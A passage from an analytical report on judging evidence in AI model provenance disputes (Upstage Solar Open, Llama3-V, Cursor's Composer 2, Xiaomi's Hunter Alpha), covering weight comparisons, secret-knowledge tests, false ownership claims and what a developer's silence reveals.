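An outsider with Upstage's data records could run Kuditipudi and colleagues' test, which depends on the order of the training text. Such records can also reveal distillation, which is possible even when a model's training starts from random weights. Upstage disclosed in its technical report that 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion training tokens were synthetic text from its earlier Solar Pro 2 and other openly published models. Upstage also used answers from GLM-4.5-Air to train a program that sorted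 questions by difficulty. Solar Open could therefore meet the ministry's rule on weights even though it had learned partly from other models' outputs.

The technical report gives enough detail to check roughly whether the run was feasible. Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and planned to finish in three months. Training eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second. This must be the speed per GPU, because the run would otherwise have taken decades. At that speed, the 480 GPUs would process 19.7 trillion tokens in about 66 days. At the initial 4,000 tokens per second, they would have needed about 119 days. The three-month schedule was therefore plausible if Upstage made most of its speed improvements early. The government had paid for the GPUs, so it could also have asked their operator how heavily Upstage had used them.

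### Who checked Upstage's records

The audience on 2 January could question Kim, but one afternoon was too short for an independent examination. Asia Business Daily reported that Upstage disclosed the model's entire training record, but no press account describes visitors running the checkpoints themselves or searching the logs for other runs.

A more thorough review followed, in which ten outside specialists from industry, universities and research institutes examined all the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). On 15 January the ministry announced that Upstage had advanced. In a transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry was asked whether it had held the other teams to the standard it applied to Naver, and it replied that they had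 all met the requirements to design their models and train the weights themselves. The panel's finding is better evidence than the session because the panel's members were specialists with a duty to look for problems, and the ministry had just shown that it was willing to disqualify a prominent company.

Praise from politicians is much weaker evidence. The science minister commended the debate on 3 January, before the evaluation began. Ha Jung-woo, the president's adviser on AI, praised the "clean resolution" at about the same time. He had received Upstage shares for advising the company in 2021, and 5,556 of them went into a blind trust after he took office, according to the company's statement in Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*. Upstage said this followed the law. Even so, he was not disinterested, and there is no sign that he had examined the records.

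Outsiders could repeat any comparison that needed only the published weights and tokenizers, but repeating the training would have required the data and hundreds of GPUs for months. An examiner could still have repeated small parts of it. Upstage would first publish a hash of every checkpoint, so that it could not alter them later. The examiner would choose a few at random, train each one on the next batches of data in the log, and see whether the result closely matched the checkpoint that followed. Upstage's batches held about 55 million tokens each, so its own cluster could have repeated 100 of them in under half an hour. To pass, a forger would need a long chain of checkpoints in which training on the logged data led from each one to the next, and producing that chain would take about as much computation as training the model honestly.

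Such a test would still be useful. Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that Upstage advanced again in the programme's second evaluation in August 2026, by which time it had its next model, Solar Open 2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) discloses that about 2.3% of the model's starting weights came from the first Solar Open. If the first model had been derived from GLM, a small share of the second model's starting weights would have been too.

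### Zhipu's name in the code

The code that Upstage released for running Solar Open carried a Zhipu copyright notice, and critics accused the company of taking Zhipu's code and tampering with the licence. Kim replied that Upstage had used parts of a public Hugging Face codebase so that more people could run the model easily. He said that the Apache 2.0 licence allowed this and that Upstage had changed the wording only to cite the source correctly. He also rejected Ko's claim about training code, arguing that major developers do not publish theirs, so nobody else can reuse it.

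That is a good answer about training code, but Upstage was less careful with the code it did reuse. In a discussion on the *Solar-Open-100B* page on Hugging Face, a user pointed out that the code file credited the dense version of GLM-4, although its structure and some distinctive variable names resembled the mixture-of-experts version. An Upstage employee confirmed this. The company prepared a corrected file, then decided to wait for a standard version in Hugging Face's software and delete its copy.

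Kim had also denied that the model's structure and code resembled those of a particular model. Upstage's technical report, dated three days after the session, states that the team chose an arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), the ministry's evaluators criticised Upstage for failing to credit open-source models properly, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect its eligibility. None of this suggests that Upstage copied weights, but Kim's denial was more reliable on that main charge than on the lesser ones, and Ko's complaint about missing credit had some merit.

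### Why people believed Upstage

Kim's denial was specific, he was in a position to know the facts, and he offered evidence that would have been dangerous to fake just before a government review. The quick response also made the denial more credible, because Upstage could hardly have fabricated months of consistent logs and checkpoints overnight. However, a company that expected an audit might have prepared false ones earlier.

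The weakness of the accusation also helped Upstage. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 10% chance that Upstage had started from GLM's weights, or odds of 1 to 9. Ko's 96.8% should not have changed those odds, because unrelated models score just as high. The near-zero correlation should have lowered them. Suppose it would occur once in 20 cases if Upstage had started from GLM, allowing for disguise or heavy retraining, and almost always if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, and the probability falls to about 0.6%. If a guilty company would have produced such convincing records only a sixth as often as an innocent one, the records lower the probability further, to about 0.1%. The starting probability and both ratios are invented, but they illustrate how anyone could have worked out much of the case for Upstage from public files. The records would have mattered more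 if the weights had left real doubt.

Ko's apology is weaker evidence than it may seem. As quoted in VentureSquare's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, he accepted criticism that it was difficult to infer shared weights from cosine similarity alone, and apologised for raising suspicions without rigorous checks. He did not say that Upstage had trained Solar Open from scratch, and he could not have known that first-hand, since he had no more access to the company's records than others who saw the session.

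The accuser heads an AI company and the apology was embarrassing for him, so he probably meant what he conceded about his method. But he was also under pressure from Upstage's demand for an apology and from the attention of senior officials. The flaw in his method would have been just as obvious if Upstage had been guilty, so he might well have apologised either way. He also apologised after the same session and criticism that had persuaded everyone else, so his apology is not independent evidence.

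Sionic's corrected analysis is a more valuable form of retraction because readers can judge it without considering why Sionic changed its mind. Sionic identified the error, tested the method on models whose origins are known, and supplied the programs. Based on LayerNorm parameters, it listed the relationship between Solar Open and GLM as "unclear" rather than declaring the models unrelated. It gave the same label to Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi.

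## Models presented as a developer's own work: Llama3-V and Composer 2

Unlike Upstage, the team behind Llama3-V could not show how it had trained its model, and two of its three members apologised five days after the launch. In March 2026 the American developer of the AI coding tool Cursor admitted that it had built its new model, Composer 2, on a Chinese one without disclosing it. Both admissions are good evidence of what the models came from, but much weaker evidence of who was to blame, whether the use had permission, and how much work the second developer had added.

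### How the Llama3-V team's story changed

Aksh Garg, Siddharth Sharma and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images as well as text, on 29 May 2024. Garg and Sharma were computer science undergraduates at Stanford. According to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, the team claimed that the model cost only $500 to train and outperformed GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude Opus, which were then among the best models. A user soon pointed out that Llama3-V closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which ModelBest had released earlier in May. ModelBest is a Beijing start-up whose founders came mostly from a Tsinghua University laboratory.

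The team first replied that its work had begun before ModelBest's release and that it had reused only the tokenizer. These claims are hard to reconcile. Either the team took the tokenizer from the May release and added it in the last few weeks before its own launch, or it got the tokenizer elsewhere and still had to explain why it matched ModelBest's. The team could not have started long before the May release anyway, because both models build on Llama 3, which Meta had released only in April.

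Yicai Global reported that the models also shared a structure and a configuration file, which lists a model's dimensions and settings. A shared tokenizer could not explain these similarities, but they don't prove that the models shared weights, because a developer can reuse another's code and settings and train new weights, as Huawei said it had done.

On 2 June Garg and Sharma conceded that "our architecture is very similar" to ModelBest's, according to Peng in the South China Morning Post. This concession covered only the model's design, which anyone could see in the files. The next day the students apologised to the original authors and announced that they were withdrawing Llama3-V.

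### What the apology could establish

Caixin Global (2024) reported that Garg and Sharma admitted failing to check the work properly, but said that Aljadery had written the code and that they had only promoted the model. Yicai Global adds that they had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof that the work was original, but had received no reply.

The apology embarrassed the students, which makes it somewhat more credible. But like Harris in *Williamson*, they admitted something damaging while shifting most of the blame to someone else. They also said they did not know how Aljadery had made the model. They were convinced by the evidence and had not seen anyone copy a file, so their apology adds little to the evidence that prompted it.

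Aljadery's silence may be more informative. A company can have many reasons to ignore a journalist, but he was ignoring two colleagues whose reputations were at stake, and they wanted something that an honest author would probably have had on his own computer. To use invented figures, suppose he would have sent it with probability 0.8 if he had trained the model himself and 0.05 if he had copied it. His failure to reply would then be nearly five times as likely if he had copied it. However, the account of the request comes from the two colleagues, who had reason to show that they had tried.

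Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist, took the team's deletion of its model and promotional articles as another sign of guilt. The deletion is weaker evidence, because frightened undergraduates might have deleted everything even if they had only reused some code.

Many news outlets described the developers as a Stanford team, and many headlines named Stanford as the developer, though the university apparently had no part in training the model. Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Lab, said he knew nothing about the project and that it seemed to be the work of "a few undergrads, some at Stanford". Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that Chinese state media used the case to disparage American research culture.

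### A test that only ModelBest could set

ModelBest's best evidence concerned the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts written in ink on bamboo strips during the Warring States period (475–221 BC). On 2 June the company confirmed that Llama3-V could read them, according to China Daily (2024). Liu said his team had scanned and annotated the slips "word by word" and had never made the data public. Yet Llama3-V had the same ability as ModelBest's model and made the same mistakes.

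This was a secret-knowledge test, and it has three steps:

1. The developer picks an ability that its model learned from unpublished data.
2. It gives the suspect model tasks that require that ability.
3. It gives the same tasks to unrelated models, which should fail.

A developer can say "that is our model" even when it is mistaken or lying. The bamboo-slip test is stronger evidence because an independent model should not be able to pass it. Once Llama3-V had passed, its makers needed to explain where the ability came from, and a $500 project would probably not have had its own collection of annotated bamboo slips. Copiers also cannot easily remove an ability they do not know about.

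The shared mistakes are better evidence than the shared successes. Tsinghua scholars have published photographs and transcriptions of the slips since 2010, so another team could in principle have trained a model to read them without ModelBest's scans. But two independent models would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. If ModelBest's model misread 20 characters, and an independent model had a one in ten chance of giving the same wrong reading for each because some characters look alike, the chance of at least 15 matches would be about one in 100 billion. The real probability would be higher, since a faded character might lead every model to the same wrong reading.

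The test does not rule out distillation, because a model trained on another model's readings of the slips would learn that model's mistakes. But to distil that ability, the Llama3-V team would have needed pictures of bamboo slips and a reason to use them. Copying the weights is a much simpler explanation, and it fits the matching structure and configuration file. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as "substantially copied", while Xu and colleagues cite it as an example of an open-source licence breach.

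ModelBest chose the examples itself and kept the data, so outsiders had to trust that it had not picked the most damaging ones. It could have let an independent examiner draw slips at random and show them to both models and several unrelated ones. It would have had to keep most of the slips private, because anyone can train a model to pass a published test.

### Cursor leaves out the base of Composer 2

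Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the company attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on a large amount of additional text, so expert readers could tell that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but Cursor did not say whose.

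This was an omission rather than a false denial, but it misled people. The Decoder's launch-day report, later updated as *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), described Composer 2 as the second generation of Cursor's "own AI model".

A developer known as Fynn discovered the base model within hours. VentureBeat explains that Fynn sent Cursor's internet traffic through a program that could read it, and found that Cursor was requesting a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably 17 March, two days before the launch. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and quickly did so again.

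The name was better evidence than miqu's, because Cursor's engineers had apparently chosen it for their own use, while miqu's uploader chose a name for the public to see and could have meant it to mislead. Cursor's name could have been left over from an abandoned experiment, but the date makes that unlikely. Outsiders could not check by comparing weights, since Cursor offers Composer 2 only as an online service.

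### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | Cursor launches Composer 2, and Fynn publishes the model's internal name |
| 19–20 March | Moonshot employees accuse Cursor of ignoring the licence, then delete their posts |
| 19–20 March | Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, acknowledges the base |
| 20 March, 19:24 UTC | Moonshot's official account congratulates Cursor and calls its access authorised |
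| 24 March or later | Cursor names Kimi K2.5 in a technical report |

The time of Moonshot's official post comes from its X identification number, which encodes the posting time. Willison (2026), a programmer, quoted the post in full on his blog at 8:29 that evening. The order of the accusations and Robinson's reply is less certain because the accusers deleted their posts.

News reports also differ on who identified the base model. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees who examined the model, while Benzinga's *Cursor Faces Backlash* dates Fynn's discovery to launch day. Both may have contributed. One Moonshot developer reportedly wrote that he had checked Composer 2's tokenizer and found that it matched Kimi's. A matching tokenizer alone would have been weaker evidence than the internal name, because anyone can reuse a public tokenizer.

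Cursor's launch post now links to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base. The researchers finished this version of the report at least four days after the admission, since its bibliography includes a web page they consulted on 24 March. The link therefore doesn't show that Cursor had disclosed the base all along.

### What the two companies' agreement adds

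By the end of 20 March, Cursor and Moonshot agreed that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Agreement between two developers is strong evidence if they have different interests and each knows the facts independently. In this case, Cursor's statement is the stronger evidence, because Cursor knew which weights it had started from, and an American company that sells to large businesses would be very unlikely to invent a Chinese base for its main model. Cursor later added details that its critics had not known. For example, its researchers say in the technical report that they also considered GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and chose Kimi K2.5 partly for its coding knowledge and its ability to keep track of changes to a file.

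Moonshot's statement adds less evidence. There is no sign that Moonshot had Composer 2's weights, so it may have relied on the tokenizer, on Fynn's discovery or on what its business partners told it. It also had good reason to welcome the publicity. The two companies' statements were not independent, since at least one of Cursor's replies linked to Moonshot's post.

Moonshot's statement that Cursor had permission is stronger evidence than Cursor's own. Cursor had reason to call its use authorised whether or not it was. Moonshot owned whatever rights there were, and by calling the use authorised it gave up a public complaint against a rich company. In the dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, Runway said it had the right to publish the model while Stability AI was calling the release a leak.

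Moonshot's statement is better evidence that it had no objection on 20 March than that Cursor had permission on 19 March. Moonshot wrote that Cursor "accesses" Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, under an "authorized commercial partnership". It did not say when the partnership began or what its terms were. WhyOps says the partnership had existed the whole time. deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* mentions speculation that Cursor had paid for a licence after the accusations spread. Moonshot's wording is compatible with either account.

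### Why Moonshot's employees contradicted the company

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The modified version allows commercial use but requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. WhyOps estimates Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, and Cursor did not display the name. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, publicly asked Cursor's co-founder why the company was not respecting the licence. Other Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor had not asked Moonshot for a licence.

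The employees and the company could both have been right. Cursor may never have approached Moonshot because it dealt with Fireworks instead. A rights holder can license the same model to different customers on different terms, so an agreement through Fireworks may have removed the duty to display the name. People who train models don't necessarily know about every contract their employer has signed. Alternatively, the employees may have described a real breach, which the two companies then settled within a day. The deleted posts fit both explanations, since Moonshot would have wanted them removed in either case.

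When employees and their company disagree, it helps to consider what each could have known. Du's job made him a good judge of whether Composer 2 resembled Kimi, but Moonshot's commercial staff would have known more about the company's contracts.

Reputation also influenced what the two companies said. VentureBeat observes that Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended on its being an AI research company, and that some customers worry about Chinese suppliers. Displaying "Kimi K2.5" in the product would have drawn attention to Cursor's use of another company's model and to that model's Chinese origin. After Fynn found the name, denying the model's origin would have been riskier than admitting it, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". For Moonshot, a popular American product was good publicity, and a public quarrel over the licence might have put off other customers.

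The admission did have consequences for Anysphere. On 29 April two committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives opened an investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). Cursor still kept Sanger's promise to name the base of its next model, crediting Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2.5 in May (Digital Applied, 2026), though its use of Kimi was already public by then. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November Anysphere, now owned by SpaceX, had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

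### Did only a quarter of the compute come from Kimi?

Robinson said about a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2 came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on Kimi K2.5, which would be surprising for a company that had just completed its first continued pretraining run.

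The claim needs separate evidence because, unlike the admission that came with it, it served Cursor's interests. Also, Robinson ran developer education, so he was probably repeating a figure from the people who trained the model.

Outsiders could estimate Moonshot's share of the training computation with a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights at a time, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.9 × 10²³ operations. To estimate Cursor's share, they would need to know how much text Cursor used and how many practice tasks the model attempted. Cursor's technical report describes both stages of training but does not appear to give these totals.

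The answer also depends on what Cursor counted. During reinforcement learning, a model may generate hundreds of steps while attempting one task before its weights change. If Cursor included the compute used to generate those attempts, Cursor's share would be much larger than if it counted only the updates to the weights. It could also have included failed experiments, or left out the training of the earlier Kimi models from which Moonshot developed K2.5. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity.

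Even an accurate figure would not reveal how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi. The technical report gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's private test | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 in Cursor's setup, 50.8 by Moonshot's figures | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 in Cursor's setup, 73.0 by Moonshot's figures | 73.7 |

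Cursor's training seems to have helped greatly on its own benchmark, which outsiders cannot run. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, the improvement over Kimi was 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi's score, but only 0.7 using Moonshot's. The other two benchmarks give good support to Robinson's main point, that Cursor had done substantial work of its own. Only Cursor's own statement supports the figure of a quarter.

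### How a dishonest developer could fake a match

ModelBest was almost certainly right about Llama3-V, but a dishonest developer could stage a similar demonstration against an innocent one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how this could be done in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. In the disputes they consider, an accuser gives a judge a set of inputs and the unusual answers that the stolen model should produce. The judge checks that both the accuser's model and the suspect's model give those answers, a test that works only if unrelated models would answer differently.

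An accuser can break that assumption with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make mistakes. These inputs often fool other models too. For example, the accuser might alter a photograph of a dog so that most image-recognition models label it a boat, then present that label as the secret mark of its own model. An independent model would also label the photograph a boat and appear to be stolen.

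Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 methods of proving ownership and found that all of them relied on tests of this general form. They then attacked five well-known methods. In realistic conditions, their false claims succeeded against every model they tried, including the one behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three methods that measure how similar two models' outputs are. After the attacks, independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. As a defence, the paper proposes requiring the suspect model to reproduce a particular signature instead of only resembling the accuser's model.

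Most of these experiments involved models that classify images, but language models have a similar weakness. Unrelated chatbots have sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT, partly because so much of ChatGPT's writing is on the web. If OpenAI had used that answer as proof of copying, it would have accused many developers who never had its weights. The bamboo-slip test is much less vulnerable because few models would have learned to read the slips, but ModelBest would still have had to try it on unrelated models to be sure.

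### Registering a test before a dispute

Developers can make their tests more credible by registering them in advance, as Mistral could have done with its watermark key. To do this, a developer publishes a dated hash of a document that lists the inputs, the expected answers and the identity of the model. The document should also contain a long random string, so that nobody can guess its contents before the developer reveals it in a dispute.

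The judge in Liu and colleagues' scheme also checks that the accuser registered its test before the suspect registered its model. This stops an accuser from finding odd behaviour in a rival's finished model and claiming to have planted it. But it does not stop Liu and colleagues' own attack. The accuser can prepare and register the doctored photographs before the rival's model exists, because they will probably fool that model as well.

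A judge should therefore also run the accuser's exact test on several models known to be independent. If they pass too, the test cannot distinguish copies from independent models. The developer should also register the pass mark, so that it cannot choose a convenient one later. Suppose independent models give up to 20% of the expected answers and known copies give at least 90%. A pass mark just above 20% would catch most copies but might also wrongly flag an unusual independent model. A pass mark of 90% would protect developers of independent models, but someone could alter a copy until it scored 85%. Liu and colleagues consider a pass mark between these extremes most sensible.

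Registration also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could register 1,000 different tests, each with a 1% chance of incriminating an innocent rival. About ten would incriminate the rival, and the developer could reveal only one of those. To prevent this, the public record should show how many tests each developer has registered, and the judge should be able to make the accuser reveal them all.

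ModelBest does not appear to have registered its bamboo-slip test, but publishing its model before Llama3-V came out gave it part of the same protection. Other people already had copies, so ModelBest could not have altered the model unnoticed to match Llama3-V's mistakes. It could still have chosen which slips to show. If it had published a hash of a few hundred scans and the model's readings of them on the day it released the model, it could have removed most of that doubt.

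## Silence about anonymous and disputed models: Hunter Alpha and Numbat

Mustafa Aljadery's silence about Llama3-V counted against him because an honest author could easily have answered his two colleagues. A company's silence is harder to interpret because the company may be protecting a launch date or may ignore all such questions. In March 2026, many users attributed Hunter Alpha, an anonymous model made by Xiaomi, to the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which did not reply when a journalist asked.

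Hunter Alpha appeared on 11 March on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to models from dozens of companies. It was free, and OpenRouter later described it as a "stealth model". Users could question it but not download it, so they could not compare its weights with those of known models.

### The clues that pointed to DeepSeek

DeepSeek was an obvious suspect because people were waiting for its next model, V4, which Chinese media expected as early as April. The Reuters article *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) describes the clues that users had found.

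| Clue | Link to DeepSeek | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About one trillion weights | Matched rumours about V4 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was about as large |
| A context window of one million tokens, the amount of text it could handle at once | Matched rumours about V4 | Any well-funded developer might have aimed for this |
| Training data up to May 2025 | DeepSeek's own chatbot gave the same date | Several companies may stop collecting text in the same month |
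| Style of reasoning | Resembled DeepSeek's models | Distillation, or similar training methods |

The first two clues came from Hunter Alpha's profile page, where its anonymous developer described the model. Users were comparing that description with press rumours about a model that nobody outside DeepSeek had seen, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence that DeepSeek made Hunter Alpha.

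The training date came from the model's own answers. When Reuters questioned it, it described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" but would not name its developer, replying, "I only know my name, my parameter scale and my context window length". Models often give wrong answers about themselves, and a developer can tell a model what to answer. Testers can learn more by asking about events whose dates they know. *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a user who turned off web search and asked several models where the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had gone in 2026. Only the newest one reportedly answered correctly. Such questions help date a model's training text but do not identify its developer.

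Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the reasoning style was probably the strongest clue, because it is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a developer trained the model. Umur Ozkul, who independently tests AI models, concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and seemed to have a different architecture. He was right, but his evidence was not conclusive either, because DeepSeek could have changed both for V4.

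Users were also more likely to suspect DeepSeek because they were already expecting a model from it. Few people would have suspected Xiaomi, which made phones and electric cars.

### Why neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter answered

Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter responded to Baptista's requests for comment. Whether or not DeepSeek had made Hunter Alpha, it would probably have ignored the question. Confirming that it had made the model would have ended its anonymous test, while a denial would have ended a flattering rumour and might have given competitors a hint about V4.

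OpenRouter almost certainly knew who had supplied the model, because it had to send users' requests to somebody's servers. But its silence was even less informative than DeepSeek's, since it would have kept quiet whoever the developer was. Developers use stealth releases to get opinions not influenced by their reputation, and OpenRouter could hardly offer that service if it named them to journalists.

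A month earlier, in February, a similar release called Pony Alpha had appeared on OpenRouter, and Zhipu confirmed five days later that it was part of its GLM-5 system. Xiaomi waited seven days. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that a developer's silence in the first week of a stealth release should do little to change anyone's view of who made the model. Silence would be stronger evidence after a few months, when the test was over and the real developer would normally want the credit.

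### Why Xiaomi's claim was credible

On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI model team, MiMo, said Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", according to a Reuters story in The Standard. MiMo-V2-Pro is a model for AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Luo Fuli, who ran the team and had worked at DeepSeek, called the release "a quiet ambush".

Xiaomi benefited from the claim. Its shares rose by up to 5.8% on the news, according to Build Fast with AI, a company that publishes reviews of AI products. Investors were also reacting to a new flagship model, so the rise does not measure how many believed the claim about Hunter Alpha. But because Xiaomi benefited, the claim was not an admission against interest. As with miqu, a company was claiming a model that people already admired.

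The claim was credible mainly because a false one would have been very easy to expose. OpenRouter knew where it had been sending the requests. If another company had built the model, it could have produced its own records, and would have had a strong reason to do so while a competitor was taking credit for its work. Xiaomi is also a listed company, so a false claim that moved its share price could have led to trouble with regulators.

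OpenRouter also supported Xiaomi's claim. Its page for the model, *Hunter Alpha* (2026), now has a notice that the model was "an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Pro", with a link to the official launch. The notice is undated, so OpenRouter may have added it some time after Xiaomi's announcement. It is still stronger evidence than press coverage, because OpenRouter knew independently who supplied the model. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*, for example, calls Xiaomi's statement a confirmation but relies on Reuters for it and adds no evidence of its own.

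Because Xiaomi had launched MiMo-V2-Pro, users could also compare the two models. An early build and a finished product may give different answers, but they should normally divide text into the same tokens and make many of the same unusual mistakes. If the models had differed in both respects, Xiaomi would have needed to explain why.

A developer can prove even more directly that it controls an anonymous online model. A sceptic could choose a random phrase and ask the company to make the model reply with it to a certain question an hour later. Only someone who controlled the service could do this reliably. The test would not prove who trained the model, however, because a company can run another developer's weights on its own servers. Xiaomi's description of Hunter Alpha as an "internal test build" also leaves open whether training began from random weights. Cursor truthfully described its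 own training of Composer 2 but left out the Chinese model it had started from. There is no particular reason to suspect Xiaomi of doing the same.

Xiaomi's claim could overcome a great deal of initial doubt. If an observer had given only a 2% chance that Xiaomi made Hunter Alpha, the prior odds would be 1 to 49. Xiaomi might have claimed the model with probability 0.8 if it had made it, but only 1 in 10,000 if it had not, because OpenRouter and the real developer could have exposed a false claim. The likelihood ratio would then be 8,000, which raises the probability to about 99.4%. These figures are invented, but a claim that several informed parties can contradict should have a very high likelihood ratio.

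Xiaomi's claim about Hunter Alpha's popularity needs separate evidence. MiMo said the model had processed more than one trillion tokens, but Baptista reported that OpenRouter's statistics showed a total of just over 160 billion on Sunday 15 March. To reach a trillion by Wednesday, the model would have had to process about 280 billion tokens a day, several times the earlier rate. Use may have grown that quickly, or the two figures may have counted different things, but neither possibility bears on who made the model.

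### The argument that silence reveals bad news

DeepSeek's silence did not mislead anyone who expected it to stay silent anyway. But in some situations, people can reasonably treat silence as an admission. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

Suppose five sellers have products worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, but each seller can get a free certificate that proves its product's value.

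1. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers will pay the average value, $30. The sellers of the $40 and $50 products can get more by showing theirs.
2. Buyers then know that the remaining products are worth $10, $20 or $30, so they will pay $20. The seller of the $30 product now shows its certificate.
3. The average of the last two products is $15, so the seller of the $20 product shows its certificate too.
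4. Only the seller of the $10 product stays silent, and buyers correctly conclude that it has the worst one.

Economists call this process unravelling, because the silent group keeps losing its best member until only the worst is left. Applied to a leaked model, the argument would be that any firm wrongly suspected of losing its weights would prove its innocence, so a firm that stayed silent must be guilty.

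The argument assumes that sellers know the value of their products and can prove it at no cost, that buyers know sellers can do this, and that everyone agrees on which news is good. If one of these conditions fails, silence becomes less informative.

Suppose a certificate costs $12. The sellers of the $40 and $50 products still buy one, because they are left with $28 and $38, more than the $20 buyers will pay for an uncertified product. The seller of the $30 product would be left with only $18, so it stays silent. Buyers can no longer assume the worst of a silent seller, since its product may be worth $10, $20 or $30.

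Ignorance has a similar effect. Suppose certificates are free again, but five more sellers, with products of the same five values, can't get one. Buyers can't tell these sellers from those who are hiding a certificate. Among the sellers with certificates, only those with the $10 and $20 products now hide them, and buyers will pay about $26 for a product without a certificate, only slightly below the $30 average for all ten products.

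### Why the argument usually fails for AI models

Proof is the condition that fails most badly for AI models. A developer can show that it made a model by producing an early checkpoint, but it has nothing comparable to show that it did not make an anonymous one. Upstage could prove where Solar Open came from because it had trained the model itself and kept the records. If people had suspected Upstage of making Hunter Alpha, it would have had to let someone search all its records, including those of secret projects, to prove that it had not. In practice, a wrongly suspected firm can usually offer only a denial, which the real developer could also issue.

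Even a truthful denial has drawbacks. It may spread a rumour that few people had heard, or reveal that a product is not ready. It also leads people to expect an answer next time. If DeepSeek had denied making Hunter Alpha, journalists would have asked about the next anonymous model on OpenRouter, and DeepSeek might really have been testing that one. It would then have had to lie, confirm, or give itself away by staying silent. A firm can avoid this problem by never commenting on such rumours, whether true or false.

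A firm may also not know the answer. Its engineers can check a weights file only after someone tells them about it and persuades them that it is worth downloading. While the firm is still investigating, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is hiding something.

Finally, people may disagree about which answer is bad news. If a firm is suspected of losing its weights, the bad news is that the model is its own. Users admired Hunter Alpha, so the bad news for DeepSeek was that it had not made the model. If the unravelling argument had applied, DeepSeek's silence would have been evidence against the rumour that it made Hunter Alpha.

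### Putting a number on silence

The likelihood ratio of silence depends on a firm's habits. Suppose a rumour that a firm made a model is equally likely to be true or false. The firm usually denies 80% of false rumours and confirms 30% of true ones, and otherwise stays silent. It is therefore silent about 70% of true rumours and 20% of false ones:

likelihood ratio of silence = 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5

The odds that the rumour is true rise from 1:1 to 3.5:1, or from a probability of 50% to 78%. If the firm never comments on rumours, true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

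| The firm's habit | Silent if the rumour is true | Silent if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 80% of false rumours and confirms 30% of true ones | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Never comments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |
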